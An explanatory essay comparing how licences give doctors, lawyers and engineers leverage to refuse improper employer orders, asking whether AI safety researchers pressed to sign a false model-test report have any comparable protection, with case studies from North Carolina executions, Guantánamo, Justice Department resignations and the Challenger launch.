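# Professional licences as leverage against employers: medicine, law and engineering compared with AI research

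## What a professional licence is, and who has one

A professional licence is legal permission to do a kind of work that is prohibited without it. Governments license doctors, lawyers, some engineers and many other occupations, mainly because the public cannot easily judge expert work before it does harm. Licensed professionals answer not only to their employer but also to an outside authority that can end their careers. If a hospital tells a doctor to discharge a patient, or a firm tells an engineer to approve a drawing, the doctor or engineer may therefore have to refuse, and can sometimes make the refusal effective.

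People who research, build and test AI systems generally hold no such licence. No binding code governs them as an occupation, and nobody can strike them off a professional register. This matters most for AI safety staff, the employees who test, assess or reduce the risks of their company's AI systems, and especially for those at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. Their findings can delay a product that the company paying them wants to release. A licence might give them leverage, meaning the ability to change what an employer does by making its preferred course difficult or impossible. Whether it would depends on several arrangements that people tend to group together under the word "profession".

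### Licences, titles and codes

Reserved work is work that the law allows only licence holders to perform or approve, such as representing somebody else in court. A protected title is a weaker restriction. In the UK, only people on the Engineering Council's register may call themselves Chartered Engineers, but anyone may design machines for a living. Certification is weaker still, because it is voluntary. It shows that someone passed a test or met a standard. Employers often ask for the CISSP, an information security certification, but the law generally doesn't require it.

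A licensing board is a public authority that grants licences and can suspend or revoke them, as the Medical Board of California does for that state's doctors. A professional body sets a profession's standards, admits its members or represents them. One example is the American Medical Association (AMA), which writes the best-known code of ethics for American doctors but cannot take away anyone's right to practise. A code of ethics is a profession's written rules of conduct, and it is binding only where an organisation can punish people who break it.

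### Duty and standing

Most American employees work at will, which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Montana is the only state to have replaced this default by statute. Forbidden reasons include race, sex and retaliation for certain kinds of report, and courts in most states add a "public policy" exception, which typically protects someone who refused to commit a crime. A professional objection is not protected by itself. British employees have somewhat more protection, since after a qualifying period their employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them.

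Because of the at-will rule, a duty to refuse and standing to refuse are separate matters. A professional with a duty to refuse can be punished for complying. Standing is a legally protected right to refuse, report or sue on professional grounds. An American lawyer has a duty not to knowingly make a false statement to a court, and can be disbarred for doing so. But a company's own lawyer who is fired for refusing to make one may lack standing, because courts in some states do not allow a claim for wrongful dismissal in that situation. Some hospital staff have standing without a duty. Under US federal law, staff at hospitals that receive certain public funds may decline on moral or religious grounds to take part in an abortion, and the hospital may not dismiss them for it.

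### The failed test

The comparisons that follow all use one example. A safety researcher at a frontier AI company tests a new model, and the model fails. A manager tells the researcher to sign a report saying it passed. The researcher can sign, refuse, withhold the signature while doing the rest of the job, report the instruction to someone, or sue if dismissed.

This is deliberately an easy case, in which the researcher knows the result and knows that the report is false. Real disputes are often less clear, because two competent people can disagree about whether a test measured anything worth measuring. But an arrangement that doesn't help the researcher here is unlikely to help in harder cases.

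### How a licence could create leverage

Suppose that the researcher held a licence, and that a board could remove it for signing a false report. The researcher would then have something to lose by complying. Write *J* for the cost of losing this job, *C* for the cost of exclusion from the whole field, and *p* for the probability that the board finds out and acts. On self-interest alone, refusing is the better choice when

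*p* × *C* > *J*.

If exclusion from the profession would be twenty times as bad for a professional as dismissal, the board has to catch and punish more than one false signature in twenty for the risk of exclusion to outweigh the threat of dismissal. Someone without a licence doesn't face that risk, so the only reasons not to sign are conscience, reputation and any general law the false report might break.

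Chinmayi Sharma, a legal scholar, relies on this mechanism in a 2025 article in the *Washington University Law Review*. Sharma would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products, complete standardised training and follow mandatory technical and ethical guidelines. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care would lose their livelihood. Sharma argues that engineers with that much at stake would refuse company directives to build more and faster where obeying risked malpractice. This argument works only if *p* is reasonably high. Sharma would leave enforcement to professional tribunals, which would investigate complaints from other engineers and the public, so much depends on how readily engineers would report and punish one another.

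A licence can also bind whoever would replace the person who refuses. One researcher's refusal does little to the company if a colleague signs the same report that afternoon. If the law allows only licence holders to sign, the colleague needs a licence too, and faces the same duty and risk. The company must then find a licence holder willing to sign anyway, or correct the report. How much the refusal hurts the company depends on how many licence holders are willing to sign.

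Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, come close to this design. They observe that an individual employee who wants to expose unethical or illegal practices in AI development "has very few options". They propose an accredited "AI Architect", whose certification a company would need to put a "Trustworthy AI" stamp on a product. They expect the architect to be "in a more secure position" than today's employee, because the company would need the architect's signature and the architect would face discipline for giving it wrongly. But a company willing to sell without the stamp would not need an architect, so the scheme has force only if customers insist on the stamp or the law requires it.

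A professional title can give its holder something to lose without preventing the employer from using someone who lacks it. For example, a Chartered Engineer who signs something false can lose the title, but the employer can usually give the work to an engineer who never had it.

### Five occupations compared

The table compares American doctors and lawyers, engineers in the US and the UK, and AI researchers. "Legal protection" means protection for someone who refuses to do something, or reports it, on professional grounds.

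| | Reserved work | Binding code | Power to remove someone from practice | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors (US)** | Diagnosing, treating and prescribing, parts of which other licensed clinicians share | State law and board rules; some states also enforce the AMA's code | State medical board | Varies by state; statutes cover some refusals, and some courts hear public-policy claims |
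| **Lawyers (US)** | Giving legal advice and representing others in court | Rules of professional conduct in each state | Usually the state's highest court | Uneven; courts in some states reject claims by in-house lawyers |
| **Professional engineers (US)** | Offering engineering services to the public and sealing certain plans | State board rules | State licensing board, for reserved work only | Varies by state; no general right to refuse and keep the job |
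| **Chartered engineers (UK)** | Almost none, apart from a few statutory roles such as inspecting large reservoirs | Rules of their professional body | None; the body can remove the title | The dismissal and whistleblower law that covers workers generally |
| **AI researchers** | None | None; ACM and IEEE codes cover members only | None | General employment and whistleblower law; a California statute protects some AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks |

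As the last column shows, even doctors and lawyers have only patchy protection against an angry employer, and it depends heavily on the state and the facts. Their licences carry firm duties and real punishments. Those duties came first, and the protection is still much weaker, which matters for any proposal to license AI researchers in order to protect them.

The engineers' rows are probably the closest to AI work. Many American engineers never need a licence, because state rules known as the industrial exemption let firms employ unlicensed engineers on their own products and plant. A frontier AI company developing its own model looks more like such a manufacturer than like a hospital. In the UK, engineers are disciplined through their membership of a professional body. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, for instance, can investigate alleged breaches of its rules of conduct and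 sanction the member responsible under its *Disciplinary Regulations* (2024).

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI development with medicine and argues that it lacks common aims and fiduciary duties (legal duties to put another person's interests first), a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Accountability bears most directly on leverage, but the missing fiduciary duty matters too. A doctor can refuse an order because the patient's interests come first, whereas a safety researcher has no patient and works for a company whose main duties are to its shareholders. Mittelstadt adds that large teams build AI systems, so people can rarely trace a fault to one member or one action. A signature on a test report is one of the few things that could help them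 do so.

### What ACM, IEEE and the conferences can enforce

AI researchers do have codes of ethics. One, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing researchers and professionals, applies to the failed test almost word for word. It classes deliberately false or misleading claims and the falsifying of data as violations, so a researcher must refuse to sign the report to comply with it (ACM, 2018). Members owe employers, users and the public objective evaluations, and must take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. They must report signs of risk, and if leaders do not act, they may need to blow the whistle after carefully assessing the facts. Members must keep confidential information private unless it is evidence of a breach of the law or the code, in which case they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities.

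Under the enforcement procedure that ACM published in 2022, an individual could complain about a member, normally within 180 days, and the chair of the ethics committee decided whether to pursue the complaint. A contested case went either to a panel of three or to ACM's elected Council, where any sanction needed the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. Possible sanctions ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences and publishing in ACM's journals. The chief executive and the chair could decline any complaint, including one about a dispute in which another organisation had "a more substantial interest". A dispute inside an AI company over a confidential test report would seem to fit that description. The ethics committee finished revising the policy in March 2024, and ACM now has a separate Appeals Committee whose decision is final.

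ACM uses these powers rarely. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the rewriting of the code, recalled that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 version, but "It didn't happen a lot". An ACM committee wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that it received five to ten complaints under the code each year, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The low number could mean that violations are rare, or equally that members see little point in complaining, since, according to the same article, ACM "cannot redress harm against individuals" and acts only on breaches of its own policies.

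The researcher could file an ACM complaint against the manager. If the manager is a member, ordering a false report and retaliating against someone who reports a violation in good faith both appear to violate ACM's code. At worst, the manager would lose ACM membership but keep the job. A manager who isn't a member would face no penalty, although ACM's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for the year to June 2024 listed work on whether to apply the code to non-members. The committee's 2023 article set out a draft policy under which ACM could tell a violator's employer about a serious finding. That might deter a plagiarist, but it probably wouldn't deter a manager whose employer gave the order.

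Mittelstadt concludes that expulsion from ACM or IEEE does not affect anyone's ability to practise, because practice requires no licence, except for software engineers in some countries. The same article cites a meta-analysis, a pooled study of earlier research, in which having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built it into their culture and actively enforced it. It also cites an experiment in which the ACM code had little effect on software engineers' decisions.

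AI conferences have their own rules, which cover a different kind of conduct. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has a code of conduct for its conferences. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, has a publication ethics policy. ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025) record that its executive approved a review process with proposed sanctions for breaches. Losing the right to publish can badly damage an academic career, but it would matter less to someone whose job is to write internal test reports. Publication rules also don't cover a report that never becomes a paper.

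The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has similar limits. Under its bylaws (2022), IEEE can censure, suspend or expel members, or remove a senior grade of membership. Each penalty requires a two-thirds vote by a hearing board and another by the directors. According to IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021), people can file complaints against members, staff, and non-members taking part in IEEE activities, which excludes the ordinary conduct of an AI company.

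Under its bylaws, IEEE "may offer support" to engineers and scientists whose adherence to its code puts their livelihood at risk. ACM's enforcement procedure has no such provision. The researcher who refused to sign could apply to IEEE's ethics committee, which would investigate and report to the directors. The directors could then publish findings in the researcher's favour, or take part in a lawsuit as *amicus curiae*, an outside party that advises the court, though only on issues of ethical principle. All of this is at the directors' discretion. IEEE's constitution also forbids it to bargain collectively over pay and working conditions, so it could not negotiate a contract that gave its members at an AI company the right to refuse.

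## Refusing an instruction as a doctor or a lawyer

Unlike AI researchers, doctors and lawyers who obey an improper instruction can lose the right to practise. Before refusing an instruction, they have to work out which rule it would break, how clear the breach is, and whom to tell. If they refuse, the employer often looks for somebody else to do the work.

A doctor who refuses an instruction usually relies on the duty of care to the patient, which a superior's order does not remove. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a surgeon asked for a patient to stay in hospital for eight more days, California's Medicaid programme agreed to pay for four, and the patient lost a leg after leaving. The appeal court held that the programme was not liable. It added that doctors who accept a payer's limits without protest, against their own medical judgement, remain responsible for the patient. A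 doctor whose hospital orders an unsafe discharge is in much the same position, and would normally object to the medical director and record the objection in the patient's notes. The hospital can give the case to a colleague, but the colleague owes the patient the same duty.

### Laws that keep companies out of clinical decisions

Most American states also limit who may give a doctor clinical orders. Laws against the corporate practice of medicine prohibit companies without a medical licence from practising medicine, and telling doctors how to treat their patients can count as practising it. The strictest of these laws bar companies from employing doctors or owning medical practices. A doctor in a state with these laws can object that a manager has no right to give a clinical order, whatever its merits.

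Oregon's corporate practice of medicine doctrine dates from a 1947 state supreme court ruling, according to National Law Review's *Oregon SB 951, Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2025), and companies have looked for ways around it since. They usually use a "friendly" professional corporation. A doctor owns the practice on paper, while a management company runs its billing and staffing under a long contract and often controls whom the doctor may sell the shares to. The company gives no formal clinical orders, but it may decide how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. The Oregon Legislature cited a medical journal article on such arrangements, "A Doctrine in Name Only", in its summary of the 2025 bill.

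Oregon's Senate Bill 951, enacted on 9 June 2025, targets these arrangements. It bars a management company from owning a majority of a practice it serves, or from controlling clinical matters such as staffing levels and the time a doctor spends with each patient. These limits took effect in January 2026 for new arrangements and will apply to existing ones from January 2029 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill*, 2025). Health Law Advisor's *Oregon SB 951 Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine* called the law the strictest in the nation. Arnall Golden Gregory's *New Oregon Law Strengthens Prohibition on the Corporate Practice of Medicine* lists restrictions on noncompetition and nondisclosure agreements among the law's main changes. Those restrictions help a doctor who refuses an instruction, because leaving is much harder if the doctor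 can't work nearby or talk about the dispute.

California's Senate Bill 351, also from 2025, bars private equity groups and hedge funds that invest in medical or dental practices from interfering with decisions such as which tests a patient needs, when to refer a patient elsewhere, or how many patients a doctor sees. It also voids contract terms that stop doctors from criticising the quality of care, and lets the state's attorney general ask a court to enforce the law.

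Neither statute guarantees a doctor's job, because a company can still look for a business reason to dismiss a doctor who refuses its instructions. Coverage is also limited, since Oregon's law exempts hospitals and California's applies only to certain investors. But the statutes do set a legal boundary around clinical decisions, which doctors can cite before having to argue about who is right about the patient.

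### Executions in North Carolina

In 2007 North Carolina's medical board stopped an employer, the state government, from going ahead with executions. A 1909 law required a doctor to be present at every execution. On 18 January the board declared that taking part in one violated medical ethics. It would not discipline a doctor merely for being present, because the law required that, but it would discipline a doctor who monitored vital signs, chose an injection site or gave technical advice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*.

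*N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (American Medical News, 2009) reported that the North Carolina Medical Board had taken its position from the American Medical Association (AMA), and was the only medical board in the country to make violating the AMA's opinion on executions punishable. It did so without passing a new regulation. The board describes its position statements as interpretations of existing law, which its staff use as guidelines when they investigate and prosecute.

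According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robinson v. Beck*, state officials first told a court that a doctor would attend executions but do nothing, and that other trained medical staff would do the work. The court blocked all executions until the governor and other senior officials decided whether a doctor had to take part. On 6 February they approved a protocol under which a doctor would monitor the prisoner's vital functions and tell the warden about any sign of undue suffering, although the board had forbidden doctors to do this.

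On 6 March the corrections department told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March as scheduled, because no doctor would risk discipline by taking part, and the court cancelled the execution. American Medical News (2007) reported that the department sued the medical board the same day, claiming that its threat of discipline had made it impossible to find doctors.

The department won in September 2007, when a trial judge ruled that the board could not forbid doctors to perform tasks that a statute gave them, and barred it from enforcing the policy. The state supreme court upheld that decision on 1 May 2009, by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the legislature had both created the board and required a doctor at executions, so the board could not use its general powers to defeat that specific requirement. The board had argued that a doctor could satisfy the statute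 by attending without helping. Justice Edward Thomas Brady, writing for the majority, called it "simply illogical" to suppose that the law required a doctor there only to occupy space. The dissenting justices thought that the policy was a valid use of the board's powers and that only the legislature should cut those powers back, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban*.

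North Carolina has not executed anyone since August 2006, but the board is only partly responsible. Its threat clearly stopped Holman's execution in March 2007. The trial judge's order removed the threat about six months later, although the appeal kept the matter uncertain until 2009. Other disputes were also under way, including one over whether officials had properly approved the new protocol, as the UNC School of Government explained. The Clearinghouse attributes the long pause to reasons unrelated to the case.

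In 2013 the legislature went further than the court had. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's current *NC General Statutes*, no board may discipline a health professional for helping with an execution, and giving the lethal drugs does not count as practising medicine. A nurse or paramedic may now do the monitoring, provided a doctor is on the premises to pronounce death afterwards. The legislature thus removed the doctors' risk of punishment and made them easier to replace if they still refused.

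Other boards did not adopt North Carolina's idea. Doctors in Georgia asked their state's board to punish colleagues who assisted executions, but Georgia's supreme court ruled in 2008 that the doctors lacked standing to file the complaint. Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham University, told American Medical News that most medical boards had been "very passive" on the issue. A refusal based on fear of discipline is weaker where doctors expect their board to do nothing.

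### Psychologists at Guantánamo

The American Psychological Association is a membership body and cannot revoke a licence. It had earlier accommodated the Pentagon over interrogations, but in August 2015 its governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Physicians for Human Rights, which welcomed the ban, noted that it also covered advising on conditions of confinement at interrogation sites. Psychologists could still work for detainees or for an independent group protecting detainees' rights.

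That December General John Kelly, who headed the military command responsible for Guantánamo, ordered psychologists to withdraw from a wide range of activities with detainees. Pentagon officials said he did so because of the new APA rules, according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. The ban had force because many states build the APA's ethics code into their licensing rules. Officials said the order would protect psychologists from breaches that could lose them their licences, according to the Times as quoted in CounterPunch. Military psychologists hold state licences like their civilian colleagues, so a state board could punish conduct that their commanders had approved.

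Individual psychologists therefore didn't have to confront a commanding officer. The employer saw the risk to their licences and changed their duties in advance. This is probably the best a professional rule can do for an employee, since the employee is never given an instruction they would have to refuse.

In January 2016 Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon official, asked the APA to reconsider its ban, which he called a "blanket prohibition", as Roll Call's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* (2016) reported. He also asked the association to confirm that its position was "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate", according to ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*. A state board would have had less reason to punish a psychologist for departing from a policy than for breaching an ethical mandate.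 The APA kept its restrictions, and in 2018 it voted down a proposal to let military psychologists work at military detention facilities again, as *Psychologists' Group Maintains Ban on Work at Military Detention Facilities* (2018) reported.

The effect on detainees is harder to judge. President Obama had ended the harshest interrogation methods in 2009, six years before the ban. The blogger Valtin (2016) argued from the careful wording of the Times report that the withdrawal was incomplete. The ban changed which staff the military used at Guantánamo, but there is little evidence that it changed the interrogations.

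### When a lawyer must refuse, and when a junior may defer

Lawyers have more detailed rules about instructions. Each state writes its own, and most follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct of the American Bar Association (ABA).

Under Model Rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw from representing a client if continuing would break the law or the professional rules. Since 2023 the rule has also required withdrawal when a client persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has explained that they cannot help with it. In other situations the lawyer may choose to withdraw, such as when the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. A lawyer with a case in court may need the judge's permission to withdraw, and must stay if the judge orders it.

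Lawyers in private practice who withdraw lose one of several clients. In-house and government lawyers have only one client, which is also their employer, so withdrawing may mean resigning unless the employer moves them to other work. The rule on when to withdraw gives them no way to keep the job.

Under Model Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer who breaks the rules is responsible even if a supervisor ordered it. However, a junior who follows a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty" has not broken them. Suppose a junior and a partner disagree about whether two clients' interests conflict. If a competent lawyer could reasonably take either view, the junior may accept the partner's decision, and the partner answers for it. If the only reasonable view is that the interests conflict, the junior has to refuse to act for both clients.

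A lawyer in the AI researcher's position could not rely on this exception, because the model failed the test and no one could reasonably argue that it passed. If the junior and the supervisor had instead disagreed about whether the test was a good one, the junior could have deferred and signed. Rule 5.2 therefore requires juniors to refuse in flagrant cases and lets the supervisor decide most others. That seems sensible, since an office where every junior could block every doubtful decision would get little done, but it also gives supervisors a reason to make bad instructions look arguable.

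A junior doctor or lawyer who objects to an instruction would normally raise the problem with their supervisor, then with someone more senior. A separate rule can require an organisation's lawyers to report serious wrongdoing to its senior officers.

These duties also bind federal prosecutors. A 1998 statute requires the US Justice Department's lawyers to follow state ethics rules "to the same extent and in the same manner" as other lawyers in the state (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). Since early 2025, the department has made it unusually hard for its lawyers to meet those duties.

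### The Adams case

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery and related offences in September 2024. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, told Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to have the case dismissed "without prejudice", meaning that the Justice Department could bring the charges again later. Bove's reasons were that the case looked political, because of its timing and the conduct of Sassoon's predecessor, and that it kept Adams from helping fully with immigration enforcement.

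Sassoon wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi two days later to ask for a meeting. In the letter (*Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon*, Wikisource, 2025), Sassoon argued that neither reason could be put to a court in good faith. Nobody in the department doubted the evidence. Sassoon wrote that dropping charges in return for help with immigration would violate the rules of professional conduct, and that leaving open the possibility of new charges would keep the mayor under threat. The dismissal also needed a judge's permission, and Sassoon predicted that the judge would examine it closely.

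Sassoon offered to resign on 13 February, and Bove accepted the same day in *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III* (2025). Bove put two of the case's prosecutors on paid leave, announced investigations into them and Sassoon, and moved the case to Washington, where other lawyers would file the motion. The letter quoted a 5 February memo from Bondi, under which any lawyer who "declines to sign a brief or appear in court" because of personal political views or judgements would face discipline and possibly dismissal.

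The legal question was closer than Sassoon's letter suggests. Prosecutors have wide discretion to drop cases, and Bove cited a ruling that gave the attorney general "a virtually absolute right" to do so. If Bove's reasons were at least arguable, Rule 5.2 protected any junior who signed the motion, and Sassoon was free to withdraw but not obliged to. If the motion in fact traded leniency for political help, the order protected nobody. The two sides disagreed partly about which description was true, and a junior lawyer had perhaps a day to decide.

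The department had trouble finding a lawyer to sign the motion. On 14 February Bove told the lawyers of the Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials, to choose two of themselves to sign it, according to Crosswell's *My Resignation Letter*. Several senior officials in Washington had already resigned, according to ABA Journal's *Senior DOJ officials resign after order to drop case*. Hagan Scotten, one of the prosecutors on leave, also resigned. Scotten explained in *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney* that Sassoon had never asked for help with the motion, so there had been nothing to refuse, but that Sassoon was right. Edward Sullivan, an experienced prosecutor in the section, eventually agreed to sign, reportedly to spare colleagues, and the department filed the motion that evening.

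In April 2025 Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges, as the Justice Department had asked, but he did so with prejudice, so the department could never bring them again. Ho could not force the government to prosecute, but he refused to leave the mayor exposed to new charges that might depend on whether he cooperated over immigration. Sassoon had raised a similar objection in her February letter. Ho might have reached the same result without it, because the court had to approve the dismissal anyway, but the letter gave him and the public an insider's account of how the order to drop the case had come about. The resignations saved neither the prosecution nor the prosecutors' jobs, but they probably helped to deprive the government of a continuing hold over the mayor.

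### Refusals that cost a job, and one that mattered later

Erez Reuveni's case is closer to the failed test, because it concerned a statement of fact. Reuveni was a senior immigration lawyer with nearly fifteen years at the department. On 4 April 2025 he told a federal judge that the government should not have deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador. An immigration judge had barred the government from sending Abrego Garcia there. According to Reuveni's whistleblower disclosure that June, his superiors then wanted an appeal brief to call Abrego Garcia a gang member and a terrorist. Reuveni refused to sign it, saying the evidence did not support the claim.

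The rule against knowingly making false statements to a court clearly applies here, even to a lawyer acting under orders. If Reuveni's account of the evidence is right, there was no arguable question on which he could defer to his superiors. The department put him on leave the next day, dismissed him within a week, and filed the appeal under other lawyers' names. Bondi said publicly that every department lawyer must "zealously advocate on behalf of the United States".

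The courts still ordered the government to facilitate Abrego Garcia's return, but Reuveni's refusal to sign contributed little to that, because an immigration official had already admitted in a sworn statement that the deportation was an error. Reuveni lost the job for refusing, and the refusal hardly slowed the department. The courts will have to decide whether the department may dismiss its lawyers so freely. In September 2026, Maurene Comey, a former Manhattan prosecutor, argued that federal prosecutors can't be fired without cause (Law360, *Maurene Comey Says DOJ's Firing Justification Is Off Base*).

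In Virginia, prosecutors' refusals may have led to the dismissal of two indictments, though nobody seems to have planned this. In September 2025 the US attorney there, Erik Siebert, left under pressure after doubting that there was enough evidence to charge two of President Trump's opponents, James Comey and Letitia James. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, was a lawyer with no experience as a prosecutor. Career staff did not take part, so Halligan presented the Comey case to the grand jury alone and was the only prosecutor to sign the indictment. The Justice Department kept punishing such refusals, and Techdirt's *DOJ Purge Continues With Firing Of Prosecutor* (2025) described another firing that October. In November, a judge ruled that Halligan's appointment was unlawful and threw out both indictments. The department appealed. Judges elsewhere had allowed cases with similar defects to continue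 because a properly appointed prosecutor had also signed, so one willing career prosecutor might have saved the indictments.

The threat of a mass resignation has also worked, at least once. In December 2020 Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official, drafted a letter to Georgia's leaders casting doubt on the presidential election result there. Clark's superiors refused to sign it. President Trump considered putting Clark in charge of the department, but dropped the idea when its senior officials made clear they would resign together. The letter never went out. The refusal succeeded because so many senior people leaving at once would have been a public disaster for the president, not because the department lacked a licensed lawyer to sign the letter, since Clark was willing to do so.

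### The department's dispute with the state bars

These refusals depend partly on fear of discipline. In the formula from the previous section, *p* is the chance that a professional body finds out about a violation and acts on it. An employer that lowers *p* weakens the employee's reason to refuse.

The Justice Department has been trying to do something like this. Its *Review of State Bar Complaints and Allegations Against Department of Justice Attorneys* (2026), a regulation proposed in March, would let the department review complaints to state bars about its current and former lawyers before those lawyers could take part in a state's investigation. The attorney general would have the right to examine the allegations first even when a state bar had opened the inquiry without a complaint. But in a case like Reuveni's, the complaint might be against the lawyer who signed the brief after another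 refused, and the attorney general reviewing it might be the person who wanted it signed.

Anyone can file a bar complaint, so supporters of the rule have reason to worry that complaints can be used to punish lawyers for taking an unpopular side rather than for dishonesty. *Comment Urging DOJ To Strengthen Proposed Rule* (2026), by the conservative legal group America First Legal, argued that activists had "weaponized" complaints to scare government lawyers out of zealous advocacy, and that the Justice Department should go further. Protect Democracy (2026) opposed the rule, as did the D.C. Bar Litigation Community's *Public Statement Opposing DOJ's Proposed Rule* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center argued that Congress had passed the 1998 statute because it didn't trust the department to police itself. The critics seem right on that point. Bars can already dismiss baseless complaints under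 existing procedures, and a review by the lawyer's own employer is a poor way to determine whether the employer gave an improper order.

On 13 May 2026 the department also sued the office that investigates lawyers in Washington, D.C., over disciplinary cases against federal officials, according to *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges* (De Haan, 2026). One of those officials, Ed Martin, had demanded as a federal prosecutor that Georgetown University's law school end its diversity programmes. *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails* (Cummings, 2026) describes the suit as part of a wider campaign to disable the D.C. discipline system. The department also tried to halt the case against Clark over the Georgia letter, and attorneys general from 20 states objected, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*.

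The local disciplinary system has kept control of at least one of these cases so far. On 24 November 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper rejected Martin's attempt to move his disciplinary case into federal court and sent it back to the D.C. board, as Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026) reported. Even if the department loses every case, its lawyers have learned that they may lose their jobs for refusing a doubtful order and may gain a powerful defender if they obey it.

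### What the AI researcher would lack

If the safety researcher refuses to sign the false report, they can cite ACM's code, but only as a member, and the manager may never have joined. Bove, by contrast, was a lawyer bound by the same kind of rules that Sassoon cited. The researcher also has no equivalent of Rule 5.2 for determining which disagreements are serious enough to justify refusing. In practice the manager decides, without the professional responsibility that a supervising lawyer would bear for the decision.

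AI testing also has no equivalent of a corporate practice law. The company owns the model, chooses the test and can lower the pass mark. An unlicensed executive may overrule the researcher on a purely technical question, whereas a management company in Oregon may not overrule a doctor on a clinical one. The researcher can complain to somebody more senior, but that person works for the same company and may want the same release date.

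The company can also replace the researcher easily. In North Carolina, the medical board reached every doctor the state might have hired by issuing one statement, but no authority can warn all the AI researchers a company might ask next. The company may not even need another researcher, since no general rule says a researcher must sign, and the manager can do it instead.

Finally, the prosecutors in the Adams case needed a judge's approval, so their objections reached somebody who could change the result. A model's test report might go only to the executives who asked for it. They could release the model relying on the manager's signature, and nobody outside the company would need to know that the researcher had refused.

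## Withholding an engineer's signature

US state laws generally require a licensed professional engineer to seal the plans for large buildings, bridges and other public works, and a manager's signature can't replace the seal. The seal is a stamp, now often electronic, with the engineer's name and licence number. A city won't issue a building permit for an office block without sealed structural drawings, and the builder can't lawfully start without the permit. An engineer who thinks a beam is too weak can therefore hold up the project by refusing to seal the drawings. The employer then has to fix the beam, change the engineer's mind, or find another licensed engineer who will seal them.

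### What the seal certifies

An engineer who seals a drawing certifies that they prepared it or directly supervised the people who did. The seal shows that a competent engineer has taken responsibility for the design, but does not guarantee that the structure will never fail. State boards forbid engineers to seal work they did not prepare or supervise. Without this rule, an employer could hire one compliant engineer to seal everything.

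The requirement for an engineer's signature usually applies only to final documents. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' rules for gas work, for example, exempt drawings marked "preliminary" or "not for construction". A company can therefore spend months on a design that its engineer dislikes, and the engineer gains leverage only when the company wants to build it.

A licensing board can fine an engineer or revoke their licence for sealing a false or careless document. Injured people can sue, and a knowingly false certificate can be a crime. Missouri's board revoked two engineers' licences after walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people. An appeal court held that the engineer who sealed the structural drawings could not pass responsibility to the colleague who had managed the job.

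### Why most engineers have nothing to withhold

Most American engineers never seal anything. By the usual estimate, about one in five holds a licence. Nobody has an exact figure, because boards count licences rather than people, many engineers are licensed in several states, and no one registers unlicensed engineers. Licences are common among civil engineers and rare among those who design cars, aircraft or computer chips.

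The industrial exemption explains much of this. Licensing exemptions of some kind exist in 53 US states and territories, according to *Professional Licensing Exemptions*, published by the National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licence holders. Massachusetts had an exemption for engineering that utility staff did "as part of their employment and for the benefit of" the utility. Abbie Goodman, the head of an association of engineering companies there, quoted it in full.

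The case for exempting manufacturers is reasonable. Unlike a bridge builder, a carmaker can crash prototypes before selling the car. It must also pay for defects and answer to a federal safety regulator. A general engineering exam is also a poor test of whether someone can design a jet engine. But NSPE argues in *Licensure Exemptions*, a position statement last revised in 2023, that exempt staff lack the enforceable duties of licensed engineers, and that someone in every chain of decisions should have a duty to put safety above everything else. NSPE's members would gain work if the exemptions ended, but it is right that exempt staff lack those duties.

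Engineers at manufacturers routinely sign approval forms, but usually only company rules require these forms, so a manager can choose a different signer or waive the signature. If an engineer refuses to sign for fear of losing a licence, the firm can give the form to someone without one.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past some of them.

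That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. At that moment the engineers had what they wanted, because NASA was treating the company's consent as necessary.

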